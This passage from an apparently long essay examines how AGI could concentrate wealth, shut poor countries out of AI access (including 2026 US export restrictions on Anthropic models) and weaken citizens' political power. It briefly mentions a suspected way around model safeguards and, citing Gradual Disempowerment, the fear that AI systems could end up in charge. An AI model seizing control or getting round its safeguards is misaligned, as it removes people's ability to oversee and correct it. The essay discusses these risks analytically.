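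A Yahoo Finance article, which a forum user reposted as *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*, puts the richest tenth's share at more than 87 per cent. The same four-group calculation then gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for 2023. Both results leave out inequality within each group, which is probably large, and the small gap between them may only reflect different definitions.

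The richest 1 per cent of US households held 31.7 per cent of total wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the largest share since records began in 1989, CBS News reported. Income inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, did not change significantly in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), although incomes have grown by nearly 30 per cent at the top and 17 per cent at the bottom since 2009. The income figures come from the Census Bureau, whose *Income in the United States* explains that they count cash income before tax and exclude non-cash benefits.

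The Federal Reserve's survey of family finances shows the same split. Between 2022 and 2025, the median wealth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31 per cent to $3.6 million, while that of families headed by someone under 35 fell by 23 per cent to $33,000 (CBS News, *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.*). Yet income inequality fell slightly over the same years (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). One likely reason is that shares can gain value for years without paying their owners any income.

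These figures leave out pensions, through which many ordinary workers own shares. The Federal Reserve lists pension rights separately, and they are spread far more evenly. In a defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), the worker has a pot of investments that can rise or fall in value. The richest 0.1 per cent hold 1.2 per cent of the money in these plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the companion series gives 10.6 per cent for the rest of the richest 1 per cent. The richest 1 per cent as a whole therefore hold just under 12 per cent of this money, compared with about half of directly counted shares and funds.

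The richest 1 per cent hold only 6.6 per cent of defined-benefit pensions, which pay a promised income for life. That share is the sum of two Federal Reserve figures, 1.6 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent and 5.0 per cent for the rest of the group. But these pensions usually depend on past salary, so pensioners gain little if share prices rise sharply. People also build up pension savings through their jobs, so the savings would cushion workers who are 60 when machines replace them but do almost nothing for people who are 20.

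### Who can buy into AI companies

Ordinary Americans can buy shares in listed companies, and in 2025, 56 per cent of families owned some, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 per cent in 2022 (ConsumerAffairs, *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*). The median holding among these families was $77,400. Only 19 per cent of all families owned shares directly (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). The rising market has made household wealth more dependent on these companies, with shares making up a record 33 per cent of it at the end of 2025 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026).

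Private companies are much harder for small savers to invest in than listed ones. When Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an American could not buy one through a workplace pension. They calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Large funds can pay experts to examine the secret technology that accounts for much of an AI company's value, but small savers cannot. Small savers can invest indirectly to some extent, because listed companies such as Microsoft own part of private ones such as OpenAI.

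If an AI company lists its shares, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, but the price will already reflect the company's growth so far, so the early gains stay with the founders, employees and private funds. Trammell and Patel also suggest that companies would have less reason to list in a very unequal world, because small savers would have so little money to offer. AI might offset this by lowering the cost of pooling small savings and of judging what a secretive company is worth.

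The lack of access to private AI companies may also raise the price of the AI shares that people can buy. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy listed AI shares as insurance against an AI boom that would leave them poorer. Because they cannot buy the private companies that would gain most, they pay extra for the listed ones. Chen, a Federal Reserve economist, had an AI system generate the paper, which presents a theoretical model rather than evidence that investors think this way. If the model is right, workers who most need the insurance have to pay a high price for it.

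### Saving, returns and compounding

According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would settle at some high level if everyone now owned capital, faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and never lost money by bad luck. But they expect it to keep rising, because the rich have historically saved a larger share of their income and earned higher returns.

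Small differences in returns add up over a lifetime. If one investor earns 20 per cent a year and another earns 15 per cent, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's grows about 8.4-fold in 50 years. If the first starts with $10 million and the second with $100,000, the second ends with about $108 million, but the first goes from having 100 times as much to having about 840 times as much.

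Such high returns are plausible only in a very fast-growing economy, which Trammell and Patel expect after full automation. With returns of 6 and 4 per cent, the gap would grow by a factor of only 2.6 over the same 50 years.

Willingness to take risks also affects who ends up with the wealth. Imagine an investment that either doubles or halves each year, with equal odds. After equal numbers of good and bad years, someone who puts all her money in it has what she started with, as does someone who keeps only cash. Someone who keeps half her money in the investment and half in cash, rebalancing every year, gains 12.5 per cent over each pair of one good and one bad year. After 25 of each, she has 19 times her starting wealth. Her strategy follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the average growth rate of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone has the same saving rate and opportunities,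 people who invest roughly like this will eventually own almost everything.

In the past, families lost their fortunes and newcomers made new ones. Trammell and Patel think both would become rarer if machines replaced labour. AI systems owned by existing investors could do the work of new entrepreneurs, and trusts could stop heirs from spending the capital. An heir who spent it anyway could never earn it back by working.

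Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give a more careful account of how automation makes wealth unequal, and one that they compare with data. The households in their model save, but each has some chance every year of losing its whole fortune, for example when an heir squanders it. Because fortunes keep disappearing, investors have to earn more than bare impatience would require before they supply more capital. In the simplest version, the gap is:

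return on wealth − impatience = *p* × *η* × capital share

Here *p* is the yearly chance of losing the fortune, and *η* measures how reluctant people are to let their spending vary over time. When automation raises the capital share, it permanently raises the return on wealth, and surviving fortunes grow faster. In the model, if the capital share, measured after depreciation, is 0.2, the richest 1 per cent of people who earn the same wage get about 2.5 per cent of that group's income. If it is 0.8, they get about 40 per cent. The simplest version of the model understates current US inequality, so Moll and colleagues add risky investments to match the data better.

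They then use the fuller model to study the automation of routine jobs since 1980. In the model, automation lowers real wages at the bottom and middle, and produces about three quarters of the rise in inequality among top incomes that other researchers have measured. This shows that automation could have had these effects, but it doesn't rule out other causes, since they chose the amount of automation to match the fall in the labour share.

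Albrecht disagrees with Moll and colleagues about how savers behave, and much of the argument over who gains from automation depends on this. As a benchmark, Albrecht assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return. Automation then cannot raise that return for long, and competition passes more of the gains on to workers. Moll and colleagues assume that savers want a higher return before they supply more capital. Under that assumption, owners keep part of the gains permanently and wages are more likely to stagnate.

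All of these calculations assume that courts will keep protecting property. Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and unstated assumptions, but he finds the unstated assumptions hard to believe. One is that the law will always respect private claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. He expects that a democracy still in control of its economy would redistribute massively long before claims grew that large, and that a small group that had seized control would do as it pleased. If either happened, saving rates would not decide who ends up rich.

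### Falling behind and being poor

A shrinking share of income does not by itself make anyone poor. The investor who ends up with $108 million has fallen far behind her rival, but she can still buy almost anything. Mowshowitz asks why it should matter that one man has a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy, though he grants that people have good reason to fear the power such wealth brings.

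Absolute poverty depends on what a person can buy. The wage in the bottom row of the table quadruples, so those workers would be better off than today unless the things they need became four times as expensive. But the cleaner who earns 20 cents an hour could starve, even in an economy that produces more than any in history. Robots might make his clothes and furniture very cheap, but his food and home also need land and energy, and he has to bid for these against the owners of data centres.

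A rich economy could easily afford to prevent that. If output per person rose sixteenfold, from $80,000 to $1.28 million, 2 per cent of it would give everyone $25,600 a year. Mowshowitz also argues that a very small tax would be enough, provided that someone can and will collect it. He adds that free markets alone would not solve the problem, because low prices do not help a person with no income.

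### A small holding, and none

A person needs $1 million to live on $50,000 a year from a 5 per cent return. The median American family's wealth, including the value of its home, was $215,900 in 2025, ConsumerAffairs reported. At a 20 per cent return, $250,000 would be enough, so very high returns could let many families with modest savings live off their assets, if they held the right ones before returns rose.

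A woman with $77,400 in shares, the median among families that have any, receives $3,870 a year at a 5 per cent return and $15,480 at 20 per cent. If she loses her job and spends all of that income, her holding never grows, while richer investors reinvest most of their returns and the gap widens. Her income could also fall. In the table, at an elasticity of 2, total capital income rises fortyfold only because there are a hundred times as many machines. Each machine earns 60 per cent less, so an owner who could not afford to add any would receive less than before.

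She may not keep the shares that long. If her wages stop before her dividends rise, she will have to sell some to pay her bills, perhaps when prices are low. CBS News reported that about 20 per cent of American households were already behind on debt payments in 2025. Small shareholders in that position would probably sell early and could not easily buy the shares back.

Forty-four per cent of American families own no shares, and Trammell and Patel estimate that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Until now, a person who started with nothing could work, save and become a small owner. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* models workers' saving as a fraction of what they earn, so when their wages approach zero, their saving does too. A 20-year-old whose parents own nothing could then acquire capital only if somebody gave it to her.

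## People in countries without AGI

Poor countries, like 20-year-olds with no savings, have had plenty of labour and little capital, and have used their labour to acquire capital. Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than its richest. Rich countries have to invent something to grow, while poor ones can import existing machines and methods and give them to people who were producing little without them. Every worker who moves from a hoe to a sewing machine adds to national income. Many countries have failed at this because it takes schools, roads and a working government.

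In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that AI could stop the gap between rich and poor countries from closing, and might widen it again. Most poor countries compete in world trade through cheap labour and natural resources, and AI may let producers manage with less of both. They stress that this is uncertain, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of large labour-saving change would justify preparing for it, and they think the real chance is higher. They also expect some countries to avoid this, such as China, which no longer relies mainly on cheap labour.

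### A gap that closes and a gap that stays

Suppose a rich country has 10 units of capital per person and a poor one has 1. As long as machines need workers, each extra machine adds less to output than the last. Let income per person be the cube root of capital per person, which gives 2.15 in the rich country and 1 in the poor one. People in both countries save 23.2 per cent of their income, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year.

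In the rich country, saving adds 0.5 units a year and wear removes 0.5, so capital stays at 10. In the poor country, saving adds 0.232 and wear removes only 0.05, so capital grows by 18 per cent in the first year. Foreign investors have a reason to speed up this growth, because new capital yields 33 per cent a year before wear in the poor country, compared with 7 per cent in the rich one.

If machines need no workers and each unit of capital produces one unit of income a year, the poor country still has an income of 1, and its capital still grows by 18 per cent. But the rich country's income rises to 10, and its capital also grows by 18 per cent.

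| Year | Capital per person, labour needed | Ratio of incomes | Capital per person, labour not needed | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 1 | 2.2 | 10 and 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 and 2.9 | 1.5 | 53 and 5.3 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 and 5.4 | 1.2 | 654 and 65 | 10 |

In the second case, people in the poor country are 65 times as rich after 25 years, far richer than they would have been if machines still needed workers. But they are still ten times poorer than their neighbours, and foreign investors no longer have any reason to favour them, because capital earns the same everywhere. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that incomes per person worldwide would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person that each country started with.

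The ratio of 10 lasts only if both countries save at the same rate and earn the same return. People in the poor country could catch up, but only by saving a larger share of their income than richer people do for decades. If they saved 30 per cent, their capital would grow by 25 per cent a year and they would catch up in about 41 years. If rich people go on saving a larger share than poor people do, the gap will widen.

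### How an exporter could become poorer

The example lets the poor country own machines that are as good as anyone's. Korinek and Stiglitz study a country that owns almost none. It makes simple goods such as clothes, which it sells abroad to buy food. Companies in rich countries combine these goods with their own capital, and world output is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ

where *K* is the world's capital, *L* is its unskilled labour and *α* is the share of income that goes to capital. Each worker earns (1 − *α*)*Y*/*L*. That is also the price of the country's exports, measured in the goods it buys with them. A labour-saving invention raises *α*.

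Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and capital's share of income, *α*, rises from a third to a half. Output per worker goes up by 12 per cent, but labour's share falls from two thirds to a half, so each worker earns 16 per cent less. The exporting country becomes poorer although the world becomes richer. If its people lived close to subsistence before, some of them could go hungry. A government can tax the winners to compensate the losers only within its own country.

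The result depends on how much capital there is. With ten units of capital per worker, the same invention would raise wages by 10 per cent, because the rise in output would outweigh the fall in workers' share of it. In the simplest version of the model, workers always gain in the long run if, as Albrecht assumes, savers go on accepting the same return. Workers can lose permanently if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because its owners may take the gains. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources.

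Some countries would suffer more than others. A garment worker in an exporting country could lose her whole income, while the farmer in Malawi would still have the food he grows for himself. Korinek and Stiglitz add that many African countries need a lot of new jobs because their working-age populations are growing quickly. China's working-age population is shrinking, so workers who lose their jobs to machines there can retire more easily.

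### What an excluded country could still sell

Natural resources are the most obvious thing left to sell, but Trammell and Patel estimate that these resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

Suppose half of the world's people live in excluded countries, and their only income comes from owning every mine, field and oil well on Earth. They would share 5 per cent of world income, so each would have a tenth of the world average. If foreigners owned half of the resources, each would have a twentieth. But if world income per person had risen sixteenfold, a twentieth of it would be 80 per cent of today's average. Assuming that the money reached ordinary people, many Malawians would be better off than today and most Italians would be much worse off.

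A mineral can give a government leverage out of proportion to its price. China has restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, to put pressure on other countries. The metals cost buyers much less than idle factories would have. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that AI may also reduce the need for natural resources, which could make resource exporters poorer in the same way as clothing exporters. A host country facing an embargo could also use its AGI to look for a substitute, and the leverage might last only until it found one.

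Energy is most valuable to its owners where it is cheap and plentiful. Trammell and Patel say American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there. Ordinary land is worth much less, because robot factories could stand almost anywhere. For the price of a typical American house, a buyer can already get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land in empty regions would become valuable only after factories and solar panels had filled the better sites.

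Some rich countries sell things that AI companies cannot yet do without. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what the American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including memory chips, wafers and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. These sales give the suppliers leverage today, but if they used it, Washington could withhold processors in return, and Brookings advises them not to treat it as a weapon. American export rules also limit this leverage, since they already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The leverage will shrink further if AGI can design and build the same machines in the United States.

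People in excluded countries could also work for foreigners who want company or care from a human, for example as hotel staff, guides or nurses. If Americans had an average income of $1.28 million, sixteen times today's, and spent 1 per cent of it on such services from an excluded country with the same population as the United States, that country would receive $12,800 per person. This is many times what an average Malawian earns now, but a fraction of what an average Italian earns. The income would be less certain if many excluded countries competed for the same tourists. Selling data to AI companies looks less promising. Korinek and Stiglitz see no evidence that it could replace the income these countries would lose, and future models may need less data.

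### What its people own abroad

An investor in Lagos who owns shares in foreign AI companies would receive dividends even if nobody in Nigeria could use the companies' products. Her government could tax those dividends, so such shares may be among the best assets that residents of a country without AGI can hold. The shares are safe only as long as the companies' home country respects foreign shareholders' rights.

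At present she has some protection. The US Supreme Court held in 1931 that the Constitution protects the property of citizens of friendly countries, so the government cannot take her shares without paying for them. It also has practical reasons to treat her well. It wants foreigners to keep investing, and its own citizens hold property abroad that other governments could seize in return.

Full automation would weaken the first of these reasons, because in the two-country example the rich country's capital grows by 18 per cent a year from its own people's savings alone. The second reason may be weak for a country such as Nigeria, which could seize few American assets compared with what the host could take.

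A foreign investor also has some protection if she can move her capital. Trammell and Patel advise investors who fear a tax or a shock in one country to prefer capital that is easy to move. High returns make moving easier because she can reinvest them elsewhere. If she starts with equal holdings in two countries and earns 5 per cent a year, she needs about a decade of reinvesting everything in one country to hold twice as much there as in the other. If she earns 100 per cent, she needs no more than a year. But moving helps only if another country offers better terms. Trammell and Patel think that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and its government could then tax foreigners heavily without losing many of them.

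A host government can take most of a foreign shareholder's income without seizing her shares. The United States withholds 30 per cent of dividends paid to foreigners unless a treaty sets a lower rate. At that rate, if she has $10 million in shares that pay 5 per cent a year, she keeps $350,000 of her $500,000 in dividends. At 90 per cent, she would keep $50,000. She cannot vote against such a tax, and American voters who live on government transfers would gain from it.

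Governments can also freeze foreign assets. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. That was a response to a war, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a private investor from a friendly country. But the safety of her shares would still depend on relations between the two governments. Heavy taxation seems a more likely danger to her than confiscation, and it would also threaten a pension fund or state fund in Lagos.

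### Three degrees of access

A country with no access to AGI can still buy what AGI makes if it has something to sell. Its companies would have to compete with foreign ones that pay almost nothing for mental work. The government could keep out machine-made goods to protect jobs, and people would live roughly as they do now while the rest of the world grew richer. A country that imports its food or medicine could not isolate itself this way.

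A country that gets access to AGI on a supplier's terms can normally use the same systems as the host country. Its hospitals might diagnose patients and its engineers might design bridges just as well. But the supplier, or the supplier's government, can raise the price, limit what the systems do or turn them off. Brookings describes this as keeping formal sovereignty while losing practical control.

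A country with independent capacity could keep running AGI even if every foreign supplier cut it off. It would need its own models, chips and electricity, and the means to replace worn-out equipment. Only the United States and China come close to this today. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for all other countries. Brookings cites estimates that private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending. American developers produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight.

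China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, about four and a half times as many as Japan. If AGI needs robots to do physical work, a country that leads in software but imports its robots will itself depend on other countries.

Far more countries use AI than run it. The American company Anthropic says that Fable 5, which it released in 2026, reached hundreds of millions of people within days. Anthropic also agreed to supply its Claude models to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers, such as Japan, France or South Korea, can compete and even lead in using AI by bringing the best available systems into their governments and economies faster than others. This is a reasonable way to raise incomes, but a supplier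 would still set the terms of their access.

Building their own leading models would be expensive for countries without AGI. Reed, introducing an interview with Anton Leicht, reports Leicht's estimate that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to do it. Five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. By contrast, the European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money in its tender for large AI data centres and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

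Money is only part of the difficulty for countries that want their own AI. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories, and plans to run them on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. Japan would control the models and the factory data, but would still need American chips. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that a coalition of countries would struggle to act together, and that the United States might offer its members separate deals to break it up. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends the more modest options of specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling efforts with other countries or buying from several suppliers.

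### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the American government showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to AI models. Anthropic had already decided on its own in April not to generally release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was good at finding security flaws, and had offered it only to a small group of firms, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*.

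On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards and called the matter a misunderstanding. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the government required a licence for each transfer to a foreigner and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular leading model.

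Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the German broadcaster DW reported.

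The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Few hospitals or power grids depend on the newest models today, so a cut-off does limited damage. The interruption also hurt American customers, which gave the US government a reason to end it. Once companies can check their users' nationality, a government will be able to cut off one country and spare everyone else, with much less harm to itself.

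The rules have since broadened. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished U.S. government framework for licensing leading models. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

New American controls on AI chips took effect on 19 November. The United States already required licences to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). It has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it suspects that chips sent there end up elsewhere (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The new rule also requires a licence for chips in any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. American officials had previously said that export controls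 did not cover renting out computing power (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Gulf state with American chips in its data centres therefore does not fully control who can use them.

### Open models and the value of a short lag

Open-weight models offer some protection to a country that loses access to an American system, because nobody can recall the copies. Brookings describes the best Chinese ones as close to the frontier and very cheap to obtain, and most estimates put such models months rather than years behind the best closed ones. If that continues, the country would still have roughly what Americans had the year before.

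A lag matters more when the leading economy grows faster. If the leader grows by 3 per cent a year, it is 1.5 per cent larger than an economy that follows six months behind. At 30 per cent a year, it is 14 per cent larger. If its output doubled every month, it would be 64 times as large.

Even the last case need not be alarming for living standards, because the follower reaches the leader's present income six months later, and its people would be rich by any earlier measure. But in a contest, only relative size matters. A country with 64 times as many robots could win a war, outbid everyone for minerals or occupy the best sites in space before the follower arrived. Cyber defence may be the first such contest, since an attacker with the newest model might find flaws that a model several months older cannot. Stanford FSI similarly suggests that countries with good open models may still want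 assured access to the best systems for a few special purposes.

The lag could also change. If AI systems did most of the research on new AI systems, the leader would speed up first, and a six-month lag would mean a larger difference in ability. Chinese companies could stop publishing their models' weights, or their government could tell them to stop. People would keep the copies they had, but those would soon be out of date.

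Hardware poses a bigger problem than the lag. A country with the weights has the know-how, but it still needs chips and power to run the model, and robots to do physical work. In the two-country example, the poor country has the same technology as the rich one from the first day and remains ten times poorer. Open weights could end a country's dependence on a software supplier without changing that ratio.

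### What a supplier's power does to policy and votes

Clark, Golder and Golder's game of exit and voice also applies to a government that is unhappy with its AI supplier. The government's complaints will work only if it could switch to another supplier and its current one needs its business more than whatever is in dispute. Open models make switching easier, while a large market, a rare mineral or a lithography industry gives the supplier more reason to keep the country as a customer. A small country that waits too long may have neither an alternative nor anything the supplier needs. Leicht warns that governments that expect AI to be available everywhere could end up scrambling for access at the last moment, on coercive terms.

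Suppose the parliament of an excluded country is considering a tax on foreign AI companies that would raise 1 per cent of national income, but the country would lose 20 per cent if the companies or their government cut off access in response. If the chance of a cut-off is more than 5 per cent, the expected loss is greater than the revenue. A sensible party would then leave the tax out of its programme, even if most voters wanted it and nobody abroad had ever mentioned it. This is domination between states, and it is hard to observe because the supplier seldom has to act.

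A supplier's government can ask for things unrelated to AI, such as the land and military bases mentioned in Reed's introduction. It may also restrict whom its customers work with. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, which Reuters reported in August 2026. Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. According to the draft, governments cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a project between, say, Japan and Germany. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

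Under such pressure, elections still decide who governs, how to share out the national income and what children learn at school. Each voter has as much influence relative to her fellow citizens as before. But on any question the supplier's government cares about, the majority can choose only among policies that government will tolerate. Unlike the tenant in Ohio, the farmer in Malawi can't vote for the officials who set those limits. A Dutch voter can't either, but her government can withhold lithography machines, so it can refuse more of what Washington asks for as long as American companies can't build such machines themselves.

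## Whether citizens keep political power when the state no longer needs their work

The tenant in Ohio votes for lawmakers who regulate AGI, so no foreign government limits what his majority can choose. But his vote counts only as long as the people in office, and the people who command the police and the army, accept the results of elections. Several writers argue that they would have less reason to do so once machines did his work. The argument has four steps:

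1. Rulers shared power with ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AGI and robots would end that need.
3. Rulers who no longer have a reason to share power take it back or let it decay.
4. Ordinary people would therefore lose their political power, unless something else gave rulers a reason to share it.

Full automation would by definition end the need for workers, and robots that can do any physical work could presumably also fight. The dispute is therefore about why rulers shared power and whether institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

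### Versions of the argument

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, argue that powerful people and organisations look after everyone else because other people make them money and can affect whether they stay in power. A state that lives on income tax builds schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, while a state that lives on oil can neglect its schools and stay rich. Many such states do poorly, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect, but worse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices.

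One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose power without any ruler deciding to take it back. In their account, companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, those that refuse fall behind their rivals, and people lose influence as a side effect. That influence goes beyond voting. A tax office relies on most people paying without being forced, a clerk can apply a harsh rule leniently, and a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that automated these jobs would still hold elections, but the winners would depend much less on anyone's cooperation.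 Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI systems could end up in charge, but their argument about the state does not depend on this. It may even be stronger if the machines are perfectly obedient, because they would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Carvalho adds that rich families might stop trading with everyone else. Today, a family that owns a car factory pays tax on the factory's profits and on the wages of its cooks and gardeners. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell little that a government could tax. He notes that even feudal lords needed peasants to work their estates. Carvalho considers this a tail risk, whereas Drago and Laine describe the intelligence curse as the default outcome.

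### The threat of revolution

Much of this literature draws on *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), which argues that European elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared a revolution and nothing else could make their promises believable. The paper does not attribute this decision to the elites' need for workers.

In a simple example, a poor household earns 10 a year. It would have 16 if poor voters set the taxes on the rich, and 13 after a revolution, which would destroy part of the economy. The poor can revolt only in some years, when they are organised or the government is weak. In those years the rich can offer the household 16, but everyone knows that the payments will stop when the danger passes.

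If the poor can revolt in one year out of ten, the offer gives them an average of 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.6 a year in the long run. That is less than the 13 they would get by revolting, so the offer would not stop them. The vote would give them 16 every year, because the poor majority would set the tax from then on. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they grant the vote to prevent one.

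If the poor could revolt in eight years out of ten, the offer would be worth 14.8, and the rich could keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, responded with a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, so the example illustrates the logic rather than the exact threshold.

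On this theory, losing their jobs could make people more dangerous to an elite. Their income would fall, and they could hope to capture factories that ran without managers. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that the poor threaten revolution most when they have the least to lose, for example in a recession. Someone without a job loses no wages by protesting. But automated police and soldiers could leave people with no chance of winning, however strong their motive.

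The theory also assumes that elites cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people become harder to exclude once they have formed parties. Their model of how people win the vote therefore cannot show whether they would lose it after automation.

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that citizens would probably lose political power, though perhaps over centuries. Drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson, it argues that industry made elites less afraid of giving people the vote. Voters could easily divide up a landowner's estate, but not a car factory, and factory owners gained from having educated workers. Industry also made elites more afraid of denying people the vote, because workers lived in cities, where crowds could gather, and served in mass armies. Automation would reverse most of this. Redistribution would be simpler and would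 not benefit owners, and strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt them.

Garfinkel also points out that democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries in which states have existed. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted about as long before disappearing. But Christianity and Islam have remained widespread for far longer, and he does not count how often trends of this length reverse, so his economic argument is a better reason for worry than the historical pattern.

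### An elite's choice

Suppose protesters demand better schools and health care from a small elite. The elite would lose 15 units by conceding, 20 by repressing the protesters, and 30 by ignoring them, because they would then strike. So it concedes. Some years later, machines do most of the protesters' work and the police are automated, so the elite would lose only 2 units from a strike and 3 from repression. It would still lose 15 by conceding, so it ignores the demand.

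| Elite's response | Cost before automation | Cost after automation | Cost after automation as a share of an income of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 15 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Repress the protesters | 20 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Ignore them and face a strike | 30 | 2 | 0.02% |

The obvious reply, shown in the last column, is that growth can make the same concession a much smaller share of the elite's income. If output grows a hundredfold and the elite's income rises from 100 to 10,000, a concession that used to take 15 per cent of that income takes 0.15 per cent. An elite that cared only about money would still refuse, because refusing would save it 13, but even slight concern for other people, its reputation or a quiet life would be enough to make it pay.

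The reply is much weaker when people demand votes. A majority with the power to tax could ask for 15 per cent of the new income, or 1,500. An elite that is kind but wants to stay rich would therefore prefer to provide schools and medicine while deciding the amount itself. People would then live well as beneficiaries, but without political power.

### What riots won

England before the Reform Act of 1832 is a good test of whether unrest wins people the vote. In 1830 and 1831, when at most 3 per cent of the population could vote, farm labourers rioted across the countryside (the Swing riots). Many smashed threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the election of 1830, held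 before the riots peaked, with that of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reforming parliament.

Constituencies near more riots moved further towards the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. On the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of those parties' gain. Labourers might have rioted more in places where voters were already turning towards reform, so Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, where the riots began before spreading along the roads. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave estimates two to five times as large. As a further check, they found that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election.

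The labourers won nothing from the Act. It raised the electorate from about 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, mainly by adding townspeople with property worth at least £10 a year. Both main parties supported using force to put down the riots. The case supports the claim that fear makes elites share power, but they may not share it with the people they fear. It also shows that workers can have political influence while machines are replacing them, although English farmers still needed the labourers at harvest.

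Rulers in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands also introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). But many large demonstrations have led to no obvious reform, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

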